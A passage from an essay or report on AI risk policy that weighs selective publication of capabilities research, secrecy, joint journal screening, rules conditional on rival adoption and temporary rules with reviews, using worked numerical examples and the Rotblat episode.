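A researcher worried about speeding up capabilities can publish selectively, for example by sharing a method only with people who will use it for safety. In the earlier example, the research lowers the risk by 3% and raises it by 1%. Because the benefit is three times the harm, restricting access is worthwhile only if the share of the harm it prevents is more than three times the share of the benefit it loses. Restrictions that prevented 80% of the harm would raise the efficacy from 2% to 2.2% if they lost 20% of the benefit,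 but would lower it to 1.9% if they lost 30%.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, since fewer people can check the work, and it depends on the restraint of everyone else who makes the same discovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody, but other scientists were making the same discovery. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, Rotblat changed his mind when war broke out, fearing that Germany was working on a bomb, and set Britain's atomic bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Joint screening can reduce the dependence on individual judgement. After two studies that some people thought could help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to check papers for such dangers and seek outside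 advice. That protects the public only if authors cannot publish elsewhere.

A government worried about leakage can write a rule that takes effect only when rivals adopt it too. If this reduced the chance of backfire in the $10 billion example from 40% to 10%, the rule would be worth $70 billion once it took effect, compared with $10 billion for the unconditional version. If the government paid nothing before the rule took effect, the conditional rule would be better as long as the chance of rivals joining was above one in seven.

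However, the rule protects nobody until it takes effect, and a single rival can block it indefinitely. If ten governments must all join and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the rule has only a 35% chance of taking effect. Requiring any seven of the ten raises this to almost 99%, but leaves up to three countries where developers can escape the rule. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay dangerous models have a similar weakness.

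Governments can also make a measure temporary. Suppose the $10 billion pays for five years of a policy whose effects build up evenly, and a review after one year would show whether the policy is doing harm. If the government then ended a harmful policy, it would lose only $20 billion to the backfire and $2 billion in costs. With the review, the policy would be worth about $45 billion, nearly as much as if the government had known from the start whether it would do harm, and people would have its protection during the first year.

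The calculation depends on noticing the harm within a year and being able to stop it. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement, but it cannot make rivals forget a published method or close the chip factories that another country built in response to export controls. Temporary rules also lose some of their effect when developers can wait for them to expire. A longer term makes waiting less attractive, but it also keeps a harmful rule in force longer.
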